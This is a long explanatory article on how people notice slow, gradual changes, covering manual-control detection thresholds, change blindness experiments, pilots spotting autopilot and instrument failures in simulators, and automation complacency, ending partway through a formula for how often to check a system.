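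*Adaptive Manual Control* (van Ham, 2021) explains that Phatak and Bekey's data came from people controlling a simulated vertical take-off aircraft. During a run, the automatic feedback of the aircraft's attitude, its rate of rotation, or both would fail. A pilot who kept steering as before then made the system unstable. Phatak and Bekey set the limit for noticing a change at twice the largest error rate seen in normal steering, and used the same number as the limit for the error itself.

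Half a century later, van Ham, Pool and Mulder (2022), in *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error*, tested those limits in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Six master's students with experience of such tasks used a side stick to keep an aircraft's pitch on a moving target, and the display showed them the error. At first, the stick's position roughly set how fast the nose rose or fell. At an unpredictable moment 33 to 45 seconds into the run, the program switched the stick almost instantly to setting the nose's acceleration, which is much harder to control. The students pressed a button when they noticed the change. After each run they saw how accurately they had tracked the target, but not whether they had been right about the change.

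In 96 runs, the median delay between the change and the button press was 6.6 seconds. Students pressed the button before the change in three runs and missed it in one.

To find out what had prompted each response, van Ham and colleagues allowed for a reaction time of 0.3 to 0.6 seconds and looked for the largest error and error rate in that window. They divided each by its standard deviation from the first part of the run and took the more extreme one as the likely trigger. By this method, an unusual error prompted 41 of the 95 button presses and an unusual error rate prompted 54. The method always produces a trigger, whether or not the student used it, so this division is only a guide.

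Most triggers were between 2 and 6 standard deviations from normal. Phatak and Bekey's limits were far too high for this task, at about 12 standard deviations for the error and 6 for the error rate. The researchers then tried a range of lower limits, using the same multiple for both signals, and found that 3.9 standard deviations was best. The table compares the students' responses with what each set of limits would have produced.

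| | Too early | 2.2 to 7.4 s after the change | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' button presses | 6.25% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 1.05% |
| Limits of 3.9 standard deviations | 9.38% | 46.9% | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| Phatak and Bekey's limits | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 92.7% |

The middle range of 2.2 to 7.4 seconds comes from an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. Any limit below 2.5 standard deviations would have produced only early responses, because ordinary steering errors often get that large.

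The new limits match the students' overall timing fairly well, but van Ham and colleagues chose the value of 3.9 to fit these same runs, and they call for tests with other kinds of change. The last column is also hard to explain with a simple limit, because the errors stayed within 3.9 standard deviations in 11 runs, yet the students missed only one change. The students must have had other evidence. They may have added up smaller errors or noticed that they were moving the stick differently. Phatak had suggested that people use their own control movements as a cue, but nobody has worked out how much these contribute.

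This result seems to conflict with Gai's, whose observers did not respond to single large deviations. The Delft experiment can't resolve this because every run contained the same change. A limit on single errors and a limit on a running total can both be tuned to give a delay of about six seconds for one kind of change. Their predictions differ only when the size of the change varies, as it did in Gai's experiment. The Delft change also made the errors grow quickly, so any sensible rule would soon have detected it.

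A limit of 3.9 standard deviations cannot explain how people notice small changes in spread either. With bell-shaped noise, about one reading in 10,000 falls outside that limit. If the standard deviation grows by 8%, roughly the change Curry and Govindaraj's observers could notice, that rises to about one in 3,300. Hardly anyone would wait for a reading so rare, so the observers were probably responding to the movement as a whole.

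Limits on error and error rate do not detect slow drift inside a control loop. While the caretaker's heat exchanger fouls, the error remains too small to distinguish from the thermometer's noise, and the error rate is zero apart from noise.

Setting limits of this kind also requires knowing the normal variation. Van Ham and colleagues could measure it in the first 30 seconds of each run, before anything had changed. A process that deteriorates gradually has no such period. Suppose the swings from the sticking valve grow by 5% a week, and the caretaker compares each week with the one before. That increase is below the thresholds that Curry and Govindaraj measured, so he would probably not notice it in any single week. After ten weeks the swings are 63% larger. If he still reacts only to errors beyond 3.9 times the current standard deviation, an error now has to reach 6.4 times the original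 standard deviation before he calls the plumber.

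## Images that change too slowly to notice

A caretaker who compares this week's swings with last week's depends on records or his memory. He may miss a slow change even if he watches the gauge as it happens. Vision researchers have found that people often miss such changes in pictures, even when they know that something will change and are searching for it.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change that is easy to see once someone points it out. People normally notice a sudden change because it produces a brief flicker or motion, called a transient. The transient draws attention to the right place, so the viewer doesn't have to remember how the picture looked before. A blink or an eye movement at the moment of the change can hide the transient. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) showed in *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'* that a distraction can hide a change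 without covering it. They briefly spattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a picture, like mud on a windscreen, and people missed large changes made elsewhere in the picture at the same moment.

A gradual change produces no sudden visual signal (a transient) that would need to be hidden. The caretaker's valve opens by 1% an hour. On a round gauge whose needle sweeps through 270 degrees, the needle moves 2.7 degrees an hour, about one-eleventh the speed of a clock's hour hand.

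### Twelve seconds of fading

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, edited photographs to remove an object or change its colour. They blended each original into its edited version over 12 seconds, in steps small enough to look continuous. When the film ended, viewers clicked where they thought the change had been.

For comparison, one group saw a blank screen for a quarter of a second between the two pictures, and a second saw the pictures swap instantly. A third saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change. Each group had 9 to 13 people.

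| Change | Instant swap | During a blank | Over 12 seconds | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| Object changes colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

The true rates for gradual changes are probably lower. If viewers who missed a change still clicked on the right place as often as the guessers did, they noticed only about 14% of the gradual colour changes and 57% of the object changes. The object changes also gave viewers an extra clue, because a chimney that is halfway gone is transparent, while a car halfway between two colours still looks ordinary.

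The size of the changed area had almost no effect on how often people noticed the change. Size mattered much more in Gai's experiment, probably because his observers had only one bar to watch, while these viewers first had to find the changing part of the picture. Simons and colleagues report that the fading was visible to anyone who attended to the right region.

People also miss slow changes in facial expressions. In *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) photographed scenes with three actors, then changed either one actor's expression or the colour of an object. Each condition had 20 students, who each saw eight changes. The students identified 81% to 85% of the sudden changes. When the change took 12 seconds, only about 15% noticed a new expression, and they did worse with colours. Students who saw a blank between the two pictures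 noticed about three times as many changes. David and colleagues did not count correct clicks that the students called guesses, which probably explains part of the gap between their rates and the earlier ones.

Surprisingly, a blank screen helps people notice the change, even though it hides the change completely. Simons and colleagues suggest that people who expect a gradual change assume they will see it happen, so they don't memorise the picture, whereas people who expect a blank know they will have to remember it. One participant in a pilot study decided on her own to rely on memory. She studied the start of each film, closed her eyes until the end, and compared the last frame with what she remembered.

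The caretaker could use the same trick by looking less often. The valve moves by 1% of its travel between hourly glances and by 24% between daily ones, so the daily comparison is much easier. This works only if he still knows yesterday's reading.

### When memory follows the scene

That memory can drift. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, rotated a scene one degree at a time, and people often came to accept a clearly different viewpoint as the original. When the researchers then returned the scene to its starting position in a single step, people who had missed the gradual rotation reliably noticed the change.

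The return looked like a change to those people. If they had kept the first view as their standard, it would have looked like a correction, so their memory must have followed the rotation without their noticing. This is direct evidence for the moving baseline that Gai's short intervals could not reveal. A caretaker used to a valve at 80% might notice something only when the plumber cleans the exchanger and the valve drops back to 50%.

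### A pull towards the recent past

Perception may lag behind a slow change, as memory does. Manassi and Whitney (2022), in *Illusion of visual stability through active perceptual serial dependence*, argue that people misperceive a slowly changing object at each moment because what they see is pulled towards what they saw a few seconds earlier. This pull is called serial dependence. According to the commentary *Serial Dependence*, a green object may look teal to someone who has just seen a similar blue one, but the pull occurs only between reasonably similar things.

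In Manassi and Whitney's main experiment, 47 people watched a 30-second film of a face ageing. The final face then stayed on the screen while they estimated its age. Each person did this once, and nobody knew beforehand that the question would be about age. Their average answer was 20.2 years, whereas people who had seen only the final face said 25.5. When the film ran from old to young, the error reversed, and a face that normally looked 13 seemed to be 18.4.

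To check that people weren't simply giving middling answers, Manassi and Whitney used a face from the middle of the range, which people judged to be 20.5 years old when they saw it alone. They judged it to be 19.1 after a film that started young and 22.1 after one that started old. Gradual ageing also distorted their judgement more than a few large jumps over the same range.

The rival explanation is that people see each moment correctly but fail to compare it with the past. Simons and Rensink (2005) describe change blindness as a general failure to retain or compare information from one moment to the next. Vo, Zwickel and Schneider (2010) explain that without a transient, a viewer has to match the current view against a memory of the scene. If failing to compare were the only problem, someone who had not noticed a face ageing should still judge its present age correctly. Manassi and Whitney's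 viewers misjudged it, which favours the pull as the explanation. But they were never asked whether they had noticed the ageing, so the experiment could not link the pull to change blindness.

Asking people whether they noticed a slow change warns them to look for one on the next trial. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, give this as one reason why there are so few studies of gradual change. They added some quick changes to each film so that they could ask about changes in general without revealing the slow one.

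In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, Frey and Whitney (2026) showed each person a single film of a cartoon couch that slowly changed colour. The film lasted up to 40 seconds and stopped at a random point. In one experiment, 198 people picked the couch's current colour from a colour wheel and then said whether they had noticed a change; 78.3% said they had not. Their choices were biased towards earlier colours, and the error grew with the length of the film. After the longest films, people chose the colour the couch had been about 27 seconds earlier. In a similar experiment with different colours, the lag was about 13 seconds.

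Frey and Whitney rejected a fixed delay as the explanation because it would have produced a constant error. They rejected Hollingworth and Henderson's proposal that an unnoticed memory keeps up with the scene for the same reason. A memory that updates only slowly would fit better, because the gap between a signal and a moving baseline grows before it settles. Time constants of roughly 14 and 47 seconds would reproduce the two gaps.

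To test whether people were just repeating an old answer, Frey and Whitney changed the couch into a boat of the same colour when they asked the question. Among 185 new participants, the average error fell from 18.1 degrees on the colour wheel to 5.6, and it no longer grew reliably with the length of the film. Frey and Whitney conclude that the bias is specific to the couch rather than to colour in general, as expected of serial dependence. But the boat's sudden appearance could have made people look afresh, which would correct an outdated memory as well as a biased perception.

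The answers of the 155 people who missed the couch changing colour are also ambiguous. The colours they chose did not reliably depend on how long they had watched, which is what one would expect if they had remembered the first colour and never checked it again. Frey and Whitney reply that the couch was still on the screen when the question appeared, so anyone who had stopped paying attention could have looked again.

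The dispute over where the pull arises predates the 2026 experiments. Manassi and Whitney cite Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017), who found no pull at the time of perception and an increasing one in working memory. The 2026 experiments cannot settle the matter independently, since Whitney is also an author of that paper, but they make it hard to maintain that people report the present accurately and go wrong only when comparing it with what came before. It is still unclear whether the error begins in seeing or in remembering.

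The answer matters little for a process that drifts over hours, because if the caretaker saw the valve as it was 27 seconds earlier, he would be wrong by less than a hundredth of a percent of its travel. The pull toward earlier images might reach further back over longer periods, but these films lasted at most 40 seconds. A memory that keeps adjusting all day is a much more likely reason for him to miss fifty hours of fouling.

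### From photographs to gauges and trend plots

The detection rates from these experiments should not be applied to a control panel. A gauge has a scale, and the caretaker knows which needle to read, whereas a photograph has no scale, no mark for the normal value and dozens of places where something could change. But the photographs changed in seconds, so a viewer who looked in the right place could see it happening, while nobody can see a needle move at 2.7 degrees an hour.

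The missing transient should therefore matter at least as much on a live gauge as in a photograph. Other movement on the panel may make drift even harder to notice. Pitman and Wilson (2025), in *Change Blindness*, asked people to find which one of several coloured triangles was gradually changing colour or orientation. Movement made changes in orientation harder to detect, especially when the triangles moved independently, but only in displays of six or more. It did not make changes in colour harder to detect. A needle shows its reading by its orientation, so drift may be particularly hard to notice on a large panel of moving needles.

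A digital readout does produce transients, because its digits flip. If the valve position is steady enough to read in whole percentages, the drift flips a digit once an hour, and the caretaker has to be looking at that moment to see it happen. If the reading is noisy, the digits flip all the time, and he can't infer the trend from the flicker.

The pull towards the past occurs with orientation, so a needle on a dial could look slightly closer to its recent position than it is, although the marks should limit the error. Numbers are less likely to be affected. The experiments with faces and couches give no reason to think that someone who looks at "63%" will see "58%", and a number is easy to write down. But a caretaker who relies on memory can still come to think of 63% as normal, just as people accepted the rotated scene. Feeling sure is no protection, since most people in the boat experiment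 were highly confident in their answer, whether or not they said they had noticed a change.

Unlike a gauge, a trend plot keeps past values on the screen. *Change Detection* (Rensink, 2002) distinguishes change from motion and from difference. On a gauge, drift is a change, and the viewer has to compare the needle with a remembered position. On a trend plot, drift is also a difference between the left and right ends of a line. The viewer needs neither a transient nor a memory of the old level to see it, so there is little reason to expect the blindness found with photographs. However, none of these experiments used a trend plot.

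This advantage disappears if the screen shows only the last hour, because the caretaker cannot see yesterday's level and must remember where the line used to be.

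## Pilots monitoring an autopilot that fails gradually

Airline pilots spend thousands of hours reading instruments. Since the 1960s, researchers have used flight simulators to measure how long pilots take to notice that an autopilot or an instrument has failed. Some of the failures were sudden, while others developed gradually over a minute or more.

### An autopilot that stops acting

Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968), in *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, tested 18 pilots who had flown almost 17,000 hours on average. Each flew 39 landing approaches in a simulated Boeing 707 with frosted windows, so they had to rely on their instruments. An autopilot guided the aircraft towards the runway, but on about six in ten approaches it failed at or below 450 feet, either in pitch (nose up or down) or in roll (banking left or right). The pilot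 then had to name the failure, disconnect the autopilot in that axis and continue by hand.

Half of these failures were passive, meaning the autopilot stopped acting. The aircraft flew on much as before until gusts and wind pushed it off course. In the other half, the autopilot slowly moved the controls the wrong way. Vreuls and colleagues list this fault as a deviation of 0.25 degrees a second. In roll, the control wheel kept turning at one degree a second, so the aircraft banked faster and faster.

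The pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive failures but only 5 of the 216 slow deviations. A miss meant that they did not respond within 30 seconds. These totals combine approaches with three levels of warning. At the lowest level, the pilots had only the small flags that appear on an instrument when it loses its signal, and these flags did not indicate an autopilot failure. The next level added a caution light, and the highest also lit a red switch for the failed axis.

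| Warning | Passive: missed | Passive: mean response (s) | Slow deviation: missed | Slow deviation: mean response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument flags only | 21 of 72 | 15.7 | 2 of 72 | 7.2 |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.3 | 2 of 72 | 6.8 |
| Caution light and labelled switch | 2 of 72 | 8.4 | 1 of 72 | 7.2 |

The slow deviation and the passive failure both developed gradually. Vreuls and colleagues considered the passive failure much harder to notice, because the pilot has to see that the autopilot has not made a necessary correction, rather than that it has actively done something wrong. With only the flags to help, the pilots let the aircraft descend by an average of 146 feet before they responded to a passive failure.

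Pilots responded to passive failures while the error was still small. In roll, the aircraft had banked by an average of only 3.2 degrees when they responded, compared with 8.8 degrees for a slow deviation. But without a warning light it had moved 30 feet sideways, compared with 15, because the small bank had lasted longer. In pitch, the nose had moved by 0.6 degrees, which Vreuls and colleagues thought was too little to have alerted anyone. They suspected that pilots combine small errors on several instruments with the rate at which those errors grow. That would resemble the running total in the MIT model, except that the evidence would come from several displays at once.

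The caution light helped little. It "simply told them to 'worry'", in the study's words, and the pilots still had to find the fault. With the light, they missed slightly fewer passive failures but also reported more failures that had not happened, so some were probably guessing. The red switch showed which axis had failed, and pressing it was the correct response. The warning system took five seconds to recognise an autopilot failure, and the pilots then needed only another two or three to respond.

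All these results came from people who were watching for failures. Vreuls and colleagues point out that the pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach.

### From one second to four minutes

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, compared faults that developed at very different speeds. They ran two studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in a simulator of a light aircraft, the Piper Malibu. The first had 29 pilots and the second 24, with some pilots in both. The pilots in the first study thought they were there to give opinions on the routine use of autopilots. Four things then went wrong during a flight of a little over an hour.

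| Fault | Speed (degrees per second) | What the researchers timed | Median (s) | Range (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll motor | 12–15 | First response | 3.1 | 1.1–4.9 |
| Excessive roll command | 6 | Immediate disconnection | 5.9 | 1.7–11.8 |
| Excessive roll command | 6 | Disconnection after overriding | 23.0 | 8.9–53.8 |
| Soft roll | 1 | Immediate disconnection | 11.5 | 4.5–21.2 |
| Soft roll | 1 | Disconnection after overriding | 26.0 | 13.2–85.1 |
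| Soft pitch (nose up) | 0.2 | Immediate disconnection | 17.4 | 6.5–31.5 |
| Soft pitch (nose up) | 0.2 | Disconnection after overriding | 50.0 | 15.2–76.2 |
| Drifting attitude indicator | Slow | First diagnosis | 34.8 | 12.7–263 |

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, gives a range of 21.2 to 85.1 seconds for the soft pitch failure. But in the original table, those numbers are the longest times for the soft roll failure, one for each way of responding.

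The ranges are wide partly because the times include any delay between noticing the fault and disconnecting the autopilot. Some pilots disconnected it as soon as they suspected a fault, while others overpowered it by hand and left it on while they worked out what was wrong. A pilot who disconnected it after 85 seconds may have noticed the roll much earlier. Pilots may have reason to wait, since some operators prefer them to work with a mildly faulty autopilot, and an owner who can describe the fault to a mechanic may save money on the repair.

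When the roll motor ran away, every pilot reacted within 4.9 seconds, but the slowest to disconnect the autopilot took 42.8 seconds. Pilots with more recent instruction took longer to disconnect after the soft roll failure. This does not mean they were less observant. They took longer largely because they were more likely to override the autopilot first.

A few extreme cases also stretch the ranges. The median time to a first diagnosis of the attitude indicator failure was 35 seconds, so the pilot who took 263 seconds was far from typical. One pilot in the second study responded to a soft pitch failure after a third of a second. At 0.2 degrees a second, the nose would have moved by less than a tenth of a degree, so the pilot had probably touched the controls for another reason. Three pilots in the first study never diagnosed the soft pitch failure and flew the aircraft by hand against an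 autopilot that was still switched on. The averages exclude their times.

Pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once took an average of 5.9 seconds to deal with the faster roll and 11.7 seconds, only twice as long, to deal with one that was six times slower. At the stated speeds, the aircraft would have banked about 35 degrees in the faster case and 12 in the slower one. The comparison is rough because each pilot chose how to respond, and the faster roll came in level flight while the slower one came during a descent. Gai found the same pattern with his ramps.

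These delays matter for certification. At the time, FAA tests of an obvious failure in cruise allowed the pilot one second to notice it and three more before starting recovery. Even the pilots who disconnected at once took longer than that, on average, when the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second. Slow faults raise a different problem, because the delay is timed only from when the pilot recognises the failure. Flight-test staff told Beringer and Harris that some faults had gone unnoticed until someone pointed them out, sometimes after the aircraft had passed the permitted limits, and that those autopilots failed certification.

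### Faults that the autopilot hides

In this aircraft, the autopilot relied on an attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings and nose are level. Like the caretaker's faulty thermometer, the indicator drifted. It slowly began to show a bank to the right that did not exist, and the autopilot responded by banking the aircraft to the left.

On average, the aircraft banked to 48 degrees, compared with 38 after the runaway roll motor, even though that motor rolled it much faster. The pilots had some help from outside the control loop: a faint horizon visible between layers of cloud. They first levelled the wings after an average of 22 seconds, but needed 59 seconds to identify the faulty instrument. During the soft pitch failure, by contrast, the attitude indicator still showed the true position of the nose, so a pilot who looked at it could see the error directly.

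A runaway trim motor was more dangerous. Pitch trim adjusts the tail so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. In the second study, the trim motor began pushing the nose down, and the autopilot pulled the other way. The aircraft hardly moved until the autopilot could no longer hold the nose up, just as the caretaker's water stayed warm until the valve was fully open.

Pilots first responded after a median of 6.1 seconds, but 13 of the 24 did not recover. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft was about to hit the ground or had exceeded its speed limit. Many of the 13 had noticed the problem and tried to solve it. Disconnecting the autopilot did not permanently stop the trim motor. The pilot had to hold down the disconnect button and then pull the correct circuit breaker, which took a median of 16 seconds.

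Half the pilots had a warning tone, but it made no clear difference, since 7 of the 13 who failed to recover had it. In the first study, every pilot had the tone, but two never heard it, perhaps because of high-frequency hearing loss. The simulated autopilot was less safe than the real model, which disconnects itself when the trim runs away, although some other models lack this safeguard.

### Flying by hand

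If an autopilot hides a fault by compensating for it, a pilot flying by hand might notice the fault sooner, because the pilot has to make the corrections. Laboratory studies in the 1960s and 1970s seemed to support this.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, describe an early experiment by Young in which people had to notice a sudden change in how a control responded. People who only watched took two to five times as long to notice it as those who held the control. But the watchers saw the screen of someone who was controlling the system and adapting to the change, and who might already have corrected an error by the time they looked for it.

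Wickens and Kessel removed this problem by giving the watchers an autopilot that did not adapt. Five people either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched the autopilot do it. At times, the relationship between the joystick and the cursor suddenly changed. People noticed the changes sooner when they were using the joystick, and were only slightly less accurate. Wickens and Kessel thought this was because people could feel their hands starting to move the joystick differently.

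The same five people did both tasks, so they could have used what they learned at the joystick when they watched the autopilot. Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, therefore repeated the experiment in 1978 with separate groups of students. The advantage of manual control was now about five times as large, and people at the joystick were both faster and more accurate. Practice at the joystick also made students better at monitoring the autopilot later, but practice at monitoring gave at most a small and short-lived benefit to students who then took over the joystick.

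This suggests that controlling a system teaches people how it normally behaves, knowledge they can use when they only watch. The evidence that they detect the change through their hands is weaker. If they relied on the feel of the joystick, removing its resistance should have made them worse at noticing changes. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens tried this and found that it did not.

Ephrath and Curry found the opposite in 1977. As Gawron describes the study, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the ground. They flew it entirely by hand, by hand in one axis only, or entirely on autopilot, in winds that ranged from calm to gusty. On some approaches, a failure pushed the aircraft off its path, sideways or vertically. Pilots took longer to notice a failure in an axis they were flying by hand, and every failure they missed was in such an axis.

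The 1968 study supports the same conclusion. On some approaches an instrument failed while the autopilot was flying normally, and on others it failed after an autopilot fault had left the pilot flying one axis by hand. Pilots missed 2 of 216 instrument failures when they were only monitoring, 24 of 216 when controlling pitch and 34 of 216 when controlling roll. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the pilots flying by hand had already dealt with one failure seconds earlier.

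In 1981, Rouse proposed a way to reconcile these results, in a passage that Gawron quotes. Manual control helps if it provides cues that reveal the failure and leaves the person enough attention to use them; otherwise it only adds work. A joystick that suddenly behaves differently provides a strong cue, and following one target leaves attention to spare. Landing an aircraft by hand takes a lot of attention, and a failure that pushes the aircraft off its path may feel like another gust.

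Workload alone does not explain the disagreement. Wickens and Kessel report that Ephrath attributed much of his result to the extra work of flying by hand. (Gawron's review describes workload as rising with automation, which conflicts with that explanation and is probably a slip.) Wickens and Kessel tested the explanation by giving people a second tracking task. The added task made detection worse with and without the joystick, but detection was still better under manual control. In the landing study, detection times did not rise steadily with workload either. The quality of the cues therefore seems to matter at least as much as spare attention.

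### When the fault builds up slowly

The joystick experiments do not establish how well people detect slow drift, because every change in them was sudden. In the 1978 experiment, people had six seconds to respond before the joystick began to return to normal.

Wickens and Kessel's own analysis gives reasons to expect manual control to help people less in detecting a slow change. If they adapt fully to the change, the error on the screen stays at its normal level, and only their changed hand movements reveal the fault. Research on the senses suggests that people give these movements less weight when the display looks normal. The baseline can also shift for someone controlling the system, as it can for someone only watching.

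Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested how quickly pilots notice slow faults. They put 20 airline and commercial pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft and told them that the purpose was to judge its realism. Each pilot met two gradual faults, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot, with four other flights mixed in to make the faults harder to anticipate. No alarm sounded. The pilots talked aloud as if to a co-pilot, and the researchers timed when they first mentioned that something was wrong.

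In one fault, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. Pilots noticed after an average of 20.4 seconds on autopilot and 20.8 seconds by hand, so flying by hand did not help them notice sooner. But on autopilot, 13 of the 20 first noticed the falling pressure reading on the engine display. When flying by hand, only 7 did, and the other 13 first noticed that the aircraft was rolling and turning or that they had to correct it.

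In the other fault, ice built up and slowly made the nose rise, and no instrument clearly showed the problem. Pilots flying by hand noticed after an average of 69.8 seconds and those on autopilot after 77.7, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Very late detections differed more, with eight pilots on autopilot noticing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand.

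Both results fit Rouse's proposal. The engine display gave pilots a useful cue that was easier to find when they were not busy flying. No such display showed the ice, but pilots flying by hand had to keep trimming the nose down, and all 20 of them said in interviews that this had alerted them. Some tested their suspicion by leaving the trim alone and letting go of the controls to see what the aircraft would do, which briefly removed the corrections that had been hiding the fault.

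This cue has limits, since two pilots flying by hand still detected the drift late. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think these pilots had been correcting the rising nose without realising it, which cancelled the drift and hid it from them, as the autopilot would have.

With the autopilot on, the best evidence of the fault was the control column (the lever that a pilot pushes or pulls to move the nose). The simulator moved the column whenever the autopilot made a correction, so the column crept forward as the ice built up. Like the caretaker's valve, it showed how much the controller was compensating. Twelve pilots noticed the fault this way, all before the stall.

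The thirteen pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the seven who did not. Two of the thirteen did not notice until the stall, compared with six of the seven. The pilots chose whether to hold the column, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Still, the column moved all the way forward before the aircraft stalled, and most of the pilots not touching it missed the movement. Newer aircraft increasingly have electronic controls that do not move with the autopilot, so pilots holding them would not feel this kind of movement.

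## Watching automation that almost never fails

The control column's movement in the icing simulation was large enough to see, so the pilots who missed it were probably not looking. A clearer display makes small changes easier to see, but it doesn't help someone who is paying attention to something else.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risk of failure warrants, and missing failures as a result. It is hard to prove, because someone first has to work out how much checking is warranted.

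### Backing up an automatic monitor

In the early 1990s, psychologists at the Catholic University of America studied complacency with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Each participant had three tasks on one screen: keeping a circle in the centre of a window with a joystick, switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitoring four engine gauges. The gauge pointers normally wobbled around the middle of their scales. Occasionally a pointer began to wobble around a different point, which counted as a malfunction.

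*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which a program took over monitoring the gauges. It detected most malfunctions, turned on a red light and corrected them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained sixteen malfunctions.

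The malfunctions were not hard to see. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that people were very good at catching the program's failures when they had only the gauges to watch, but much worse when they had all three tasks to do. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, brought together several experiments with the same simulation. In one, people without pilot training caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves, but only about 32% of those that the program missed. Eight experienced pilots fell from about 70% to about 55%.

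People also missed more failures when the program's reliability stayed constant. In the 1992 experiment, with 24 people, some had a program that caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, 14 for half of them and 9 for the other half. The rest had a program that alternated between those two levels every ten minutes, so both groups had the same average number of failures to catch. Detection passed 80% after the fourth block for people with the changing program, but stayed low for people with the constant one. In the later experiment, with 40 people, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

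Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. For the last 20 minutes, the program stopped detecting malfunctions. People used to constant reliability then caught more of them than before, but still fewer than the others did.

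These pointers shifted to a new position and stayed there, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow drift. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, the target occasionally drifted slowly while software handled the tracking task, and participants later reported only half of these drifts. Only six people had this version of the task, and they answered from memory, so a drift that someone saw and forgot counted as a miss.

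### Pilots with their minds elsewhere

An operator can have the right instrument in view and still miss what it shows. Casner and Schooler (2015) in *Vigilance impossible* put sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots in a full-motion simulator and asked them to monitor while a colleague flew. One routine duty of the monitoring pilot is to call out as the aircraft climbs or descends to an assigned altitude. The altitude is displayed throughout, and the pilot knows the callout will be needed.

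The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and an experimenter sat behind them. They still missed 35 of 142 callouts, and only one pilot made all nine of their callouts. Pilots made 42% of the callouts that were due while they were talking or operating equipment, compared with 82% of those due while they were only monitoring.

About every two minutes, the experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. The pilot's thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 36% of the time. This share was about 10% when the pilot was busy with another task and 43% when the pilot was free to monitor. Other duties therefore kept pilots' minds on the flight but also made them miss callouts.

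The table sorts the callouts by what the pilot reported thinking about at the next question.

| Next reported thought | Callouts made during arrival | Callouts made during approach |
|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| About something else | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

During the arrival, one assigned altitude followed another almost without a break. During the approach, pilots had to wait for air traffic control to issue each new altitude, and 32 of their 38 stray thoughts occurred during those waits. Casner and Schooler infer that pilots partly controlled when they daydreamed, and could do so without consequence when the schedule left them time.

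The evidence that wandering thoughts caused particular misses is weaker. Whether pilots made a callout was related to what they reported up to two minutes afterwards, but not to what they reported before it. One of the four groups in the table contains only 13 callouts. Of the 35 misses, Casner and Schooler connect 8 with mind wandering, 9 with other tasks and 6 with both, which leaves 12 unexplained.

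Responsibility also seemed to affect how often pilots' minds wandered. When the aircraft flew on full automation, both pilots had little to do but watch. The pilot in charge of the controls reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, and the monitoring pilot 41%. People may feel less involved when they are only backing up someone else.

In UCSB's press release *Mission Impossible?*, Casner concludes that monitoring is "a job for a robot, not a human being". The gauge program in the flight simulation was such a robot. If its designers expect a person to catch its mistakes, they have replaced one monitoring job with another in which failures are rarer.

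### Does attention run down?

Casner and Schooler also looked for the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer a person keeps watch. Laboratory researchers have reported it since the 1940s, usually in people asked to stare at a display for a long time. Many of them think watching is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others think people learn that the display rarely needs attention and turn to something more rewarding.

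Critics doubt that the laboratory result applies to real work. Mackie argued in 1987, as Casner and Schooler recount, that people outside the laboratory rarely have the chance to sit and stare. The airline pilots fit his argument because they rarely went more than a few minutes without another task. They were not significantly less successful at the third callout of a watch than at the first, and their minds wandered as much at the start as later.

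Each watch lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, but Casner and Schooler say that most of the decline seen in the laboratory happens within the first 15 minutes. Their experiment was also small. With about 47 callouts at each stage and a success rate of about 75%, a fall of up to roughly 17 percentage points could not be distinguished from chance, so the result is evidence against a steep decline but not against a moderate one.

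More recent driving research suggests that detection can decline in realistic tasks. People in a simulated car with partial automation watched for hazards the automation might not handle. Their detection got worse over a 40-minute drive and was poorer when monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which fits exhaustion better than boredom.

In the flight simulation, the group with changing reliability did the same three tasks for just as long as the group with constant reliability, but their detection improved. Time on watch alone therefore can't explain why the constant-reliability group did badly.

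The dispute matters less when drift takes days. The caretaker glances at his panel and leaves, rather than staring at it until his attention fails, so how long he stays away matters most.

### When it makes sense to look less often

Staying away can be sensible. Suppose that sudden faults occur at a rate of λ per hour, that each check costs c, and that each hour of an unnoticed fault costs C. A caretaker who checks every T hours finds a fault T/2 hours after it starts, on average. As long as faults are rare, his cost per hour is

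c/T + λCT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λC))

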